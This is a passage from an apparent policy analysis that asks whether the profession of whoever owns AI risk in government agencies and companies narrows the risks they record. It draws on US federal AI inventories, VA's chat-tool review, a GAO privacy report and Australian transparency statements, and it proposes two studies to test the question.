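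Agencies also use different procedures to decide. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) describes a Safety, Rights, and Security Review Committee at the Transportation Department, which advises the chief data and AI officer on whether a use could significantly affect people. The Energy Department formed an agency-wide working group and gave it a checklist. If such groups work, the label should depend less on the CAIO's background. The inventories don't show whether this happens, and Transportation was among the departments with no update in April.

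The most useful comparison is between uses within VA, where the owner, mission and law are the same. Government Executive (2026) reported that VA gave the high-impact label to a use called "Summarization of Clinical Data" and even to a cybersecurity tool that detects unusual behaviour on its network. VA did not give that label to the general chat tools, although summarising patient care was among clinicians' most common uses of them.

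The same officials therefore recognised a risk in a tool built for clinical work but missed a very similar risk in a general-purpose tool. The more likely reason seems to be that people sorted uses by purpose, and the general-purpose tool had no stated clinical purpose. Technologists' tendency to overlook clinical risks is a poor explanation, because the health administration's own National AI Institute, which sits in its digital health office, did no better than the IT office at involving the patient safety centre.

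VA responded to the inspector general's January 2026 warning. VA OIG found that the patient safety centre and the AI teams had begun to communicate more, and that VA had started work on letting staff report AI-related events through the patient safety system. The Under Secretary for Health later agreed with the recommendation to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact.

### Privacy risks that the central guidance leaves out

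An owner can also miss a risk because nobody above them has named it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this problem for privacy risks in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It brought together 12 experts for three days in January 2025, listed ten privacy risks from AI and 13 challenges in dealing with them, and then compared the list with OMB's guidance.

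OMB had told agencies to update their privacy policies for AI but had not specified which privacy risks to consider. GAO judged that OMB guidance could reasonably address ten of the challenges. OMB had fully addressed two, on staff skills and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections in place, and had partly addressed the other eight. For example, it encouraged agencies to measure how well purchased AI performs but suggested no ways to measure privacy. GAO recommended that OMB fill the gaps with new guidance or by getting agencies to share what they know. OMB did not comment.

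A security-minded owner could miss some of the ten risks on the list. A security team would check for poor protection of data and probably for improper disclosure. It would have less reason to ask whether an agency was using health records for a purpose patients never agreed to, or combining harmless facts about a person into a revealing profile, since neither involves an attacker. GAO's experts said that red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, can help with privacy but typically concentrate on security and can miss subtler problems.

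GAO's finding concerns the instructions that all the agencies received. GAO did not examine whether agencies with different kinds of CAIO had missed different privacy risks. In 2022, privacy officials at 20 of the 24 largest agencies had already told GAO that they found it hard to apply privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI. At 13 of the 20, officials blamed missing guidance or a lack of expertise. These officials were privacy specialists, so a professional interest in privacy had not been enough for them to know what to look for.

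### Two Australian transparency statements

The two statements compared here come from Australian departments whose accountable officials both work in technology. The official is the head of the information and communication technology division in the Department of Finance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* and the CIO in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*. Comparing the statements can test whether technologists describe risk the same way, though two out of more than a hundred can't show what is typical.

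| Kind of risk | Finance | Industry, Science and Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Detailed limits on what information staff may enter into which tool | Only a general aim of "secure" AI |
| Legal compliance | Privacy policy; commitment to follow laws and policy | Policy on freedom of information, record keeping and privacy |
| Accuracy | Not named | Staff must review every output and treat it as a draft |
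| Unfair treatment | Only through Australia's AI Ethics Principles | Only through "ethical considerations" in the staff policy |
| Effects on staff | Tracks productivity; no harm named | Not named |
| Severe misuse or loss of control | Not named for its own use | Not named for its own use |

Finance nearly fits the suspected pattern. Its most concrete rules concern leaks, such as a ban on entering personal, sensitive or classified information into public AI tools. It monitors compliance through its information security and governance frameworks. Industry, with a CIO in charge, barely mentions security but has a firm rule about accuracy.

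Neither department lists unfair treatment as a separate risk. The omission matters less at Finance, which does not use AI for administrative decisions or fraud detection. Its list of risks can be short without being too narrow if it has already ruled out the systems that would add to it. Finance also refuses any AI use that still carries a medium or high risk after safeguards, but this rule only covers risks that an assessor has noticed.

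Industry has no such excuse, because it uses AI to support administrative decisions and in compliance and fraud detection. It requires a human to be involved wherever AI could significantly affect the public. That should catch some wrong answers, but a person who checks one case at a time may not notice that a tool treats one group worse than another.

APS AI Tracker marks several passages in both statements as template language that other agencies also use. Template language in a CIO's statement is weak evidence of what the CIO notices.

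### Why company evidence is harder to use

Companies seldom publish their AI risk registers, so outsiders have to rely on surveys of executives and the risk sections of listed companies' annual reports. Neither is a good way to measure whether the choice of executive narrows the range of risks a company notices.

A survey usually gives respondents a list of risks and asks which ones concern them or are being worked on. That list reminds a security chief of unfairness and inaccuracy, much as managers in the experiments named a wider range of problems when researchers encouraged them to. The survey also counts a risk as treated if a respondent ticks a box. A company that has written a sentence about bias in its AI policy could tick the same box as one that compares error rates every month.

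Companies use annual reports to tell investors what might hurt their finances. A retailer might warn that biased hiring software could lead to lawsuits. A researcher counting headings would file this under legal risk, even though the underlying risk is unfair treatment. Lawyers would probably word the warning in terms of lawsuits whichever executive owned AI risk. The report might omit harm to staff who lose skills, or to customers who never complain, because it has no measurable cost to the company.

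Rankings in such sources would therefore be weak evidence of whether the executives who own AI risk see it narrowly, as a high ranking for security or compliance might suggest, or more broadly, as a high ranking for inaccuracy might. Researchers would learn more from a few dozen complete registers that record the owner's job and the action taken on each risk than from another thousand survey responses.

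### Other reasons a register might look narrow

If a researcher obtained those registers and found that they mostly listed security and compliance risks, the owner's profession would be one of several possible explanations.

The federal record best supports the explanation that central rules shape agencies' AI records. OMB's form, the gaps that GAO found and Homeland Security's new wording for its privacy officer all influence records in the same direction, whoever is in charge. But common rules can't explain why Health and Human Services and Homeland Security labelled their systems so differently, since both had the same rules and CIOs in the same role.

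Pressure to adopt AI is the most plausible explanation for what happened at VA. FedScoop reported that the inspector general found leaders' wish to reduce barriers to innovation had influenced their oversight decisions. This pressure might also explain why security reviews in particular still get done. A federal system needs an authorisation to operate before it can run, so even a hurried team has to complete the security review. But the team can postpone a fairness test, or avoid it by deciding that the system is not high-impact. The resulting file would emphasise security, much as it would if a security specialist had written it.

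Ease of measurement also affects which risks get recorded. People can easily note whether an authorisation exists or link to a privacy assessment. Recording unfair treatment takes much more work, and busy people in any profession will fill in the easier fields first.

Recent incidents could also affect which risks get recorded. VA improved its reporting only after an inspector's warning, and a company that has just lost customer data will write more about security for a while. If incidents were the main cause, risk registers would change after each scandal and later return to their earlier pattern, even if the same executive still owned AI risk. The federal inventories come out too rarely to show whether this happens.

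Mission or industry clearly affects the federal figures, and it would affect company figures too. A bank has regulators who ask about its models, a hospital has patients who can die from a wrong answer, and a software company has attackers testing its products every day. Companies also tend to choose an owner to suit those risks, so it is hard to tell whether the industry or the owner explains which risks get noticed.

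These explanations can also involve the executive's profession. Under pressure, a CISO may skip the fairness test because it seems least important, while a civil rights lawyer may skip the penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the system. The records described above can't rule this out, and doing so would take a different kind of study.

### Two studies that would separate the explanations

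One study would randomly assign reviewers to real systems. The 110 federal uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then exempted would make a good pool, because reasonable people could disagree about them. Researchers might choose 40 and recruit 20 security chiefs, 20 lawyers and 20 managers who run public services. Each reviewer would examine four systems, for a total of 240 reviews, with two reviewers from each profession per system. The reviewers would list the risks, decide whether the system was high-impact and say what safeguards it needed. A mixed panel would separately decide which risks should change the decision.

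All six reviewers would see the same system under the same rules, so differences in law, mission and recent incidents could not explain their disagreements. Having two reviewers from each profession would help separate the effect of profession from differences between individuals. If two security chiefs agreed on 60% of the important risks and a security chief and a lawyer agreed on 55%, profession would explain very little of the disagreement, but it would explain a lot if the second figure were 20%.

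The study's weakness is that its reviewers would have no budget, boss or deadline, so it would measure the effect of training and habit alone. A large effect in the study could disappear in a real office, where everyone fills in the same form.

The other study would follow real organisations before and after the owner changed. Researchers would collect several years of risk records and have someone who didn't know who the owner was sort the risks by kind. They would then compare three groups. Suppose the share of entries that mention unfair treatment started at 10% in all of them:

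| What happened to the owner | Share before | Share after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same owner throughout | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| One technology executive replaced another | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| A service manager replaced a technology executive | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The change of profession accounts for 7 of the 15 points. Another 5 happened everywhere, perhaps because of a new law, and 3 came with any new owner, who may reread old files that the predecessor had stopped questioning. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the service manager with all 15.

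VA would belong in the middle group because its CAIO role passed from the chief technology officer to a deputy chief technology officer, which changed the person but not the profession. The study would need cases like this to separate the effect of a new profession from the effect of a new person.

Timing is the main difficulty in studying a change of owner. Many US agencies got new CAIOs in 2025, just as OMB rewrote the rules and the inventory form, so 2025 would be a poor year to study. When organisations replace a CIO with a lawyer, they also tend to do so because they have already started to worry about the law. The best cases to study would be those where the previous owner retired, fell ill or left for an unrelated job.

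Researchers would also need to follow each system from year to year, which is harder because some agencies don't give their use cases lasting identification numbers. They would also need to save each version of the inventory. When Customs and Border Protection relabelled its identity tool for travellers, the earlier answers about safeguards disappeared from the current inventory, and only someone who had kept the January version could tell they had been there.
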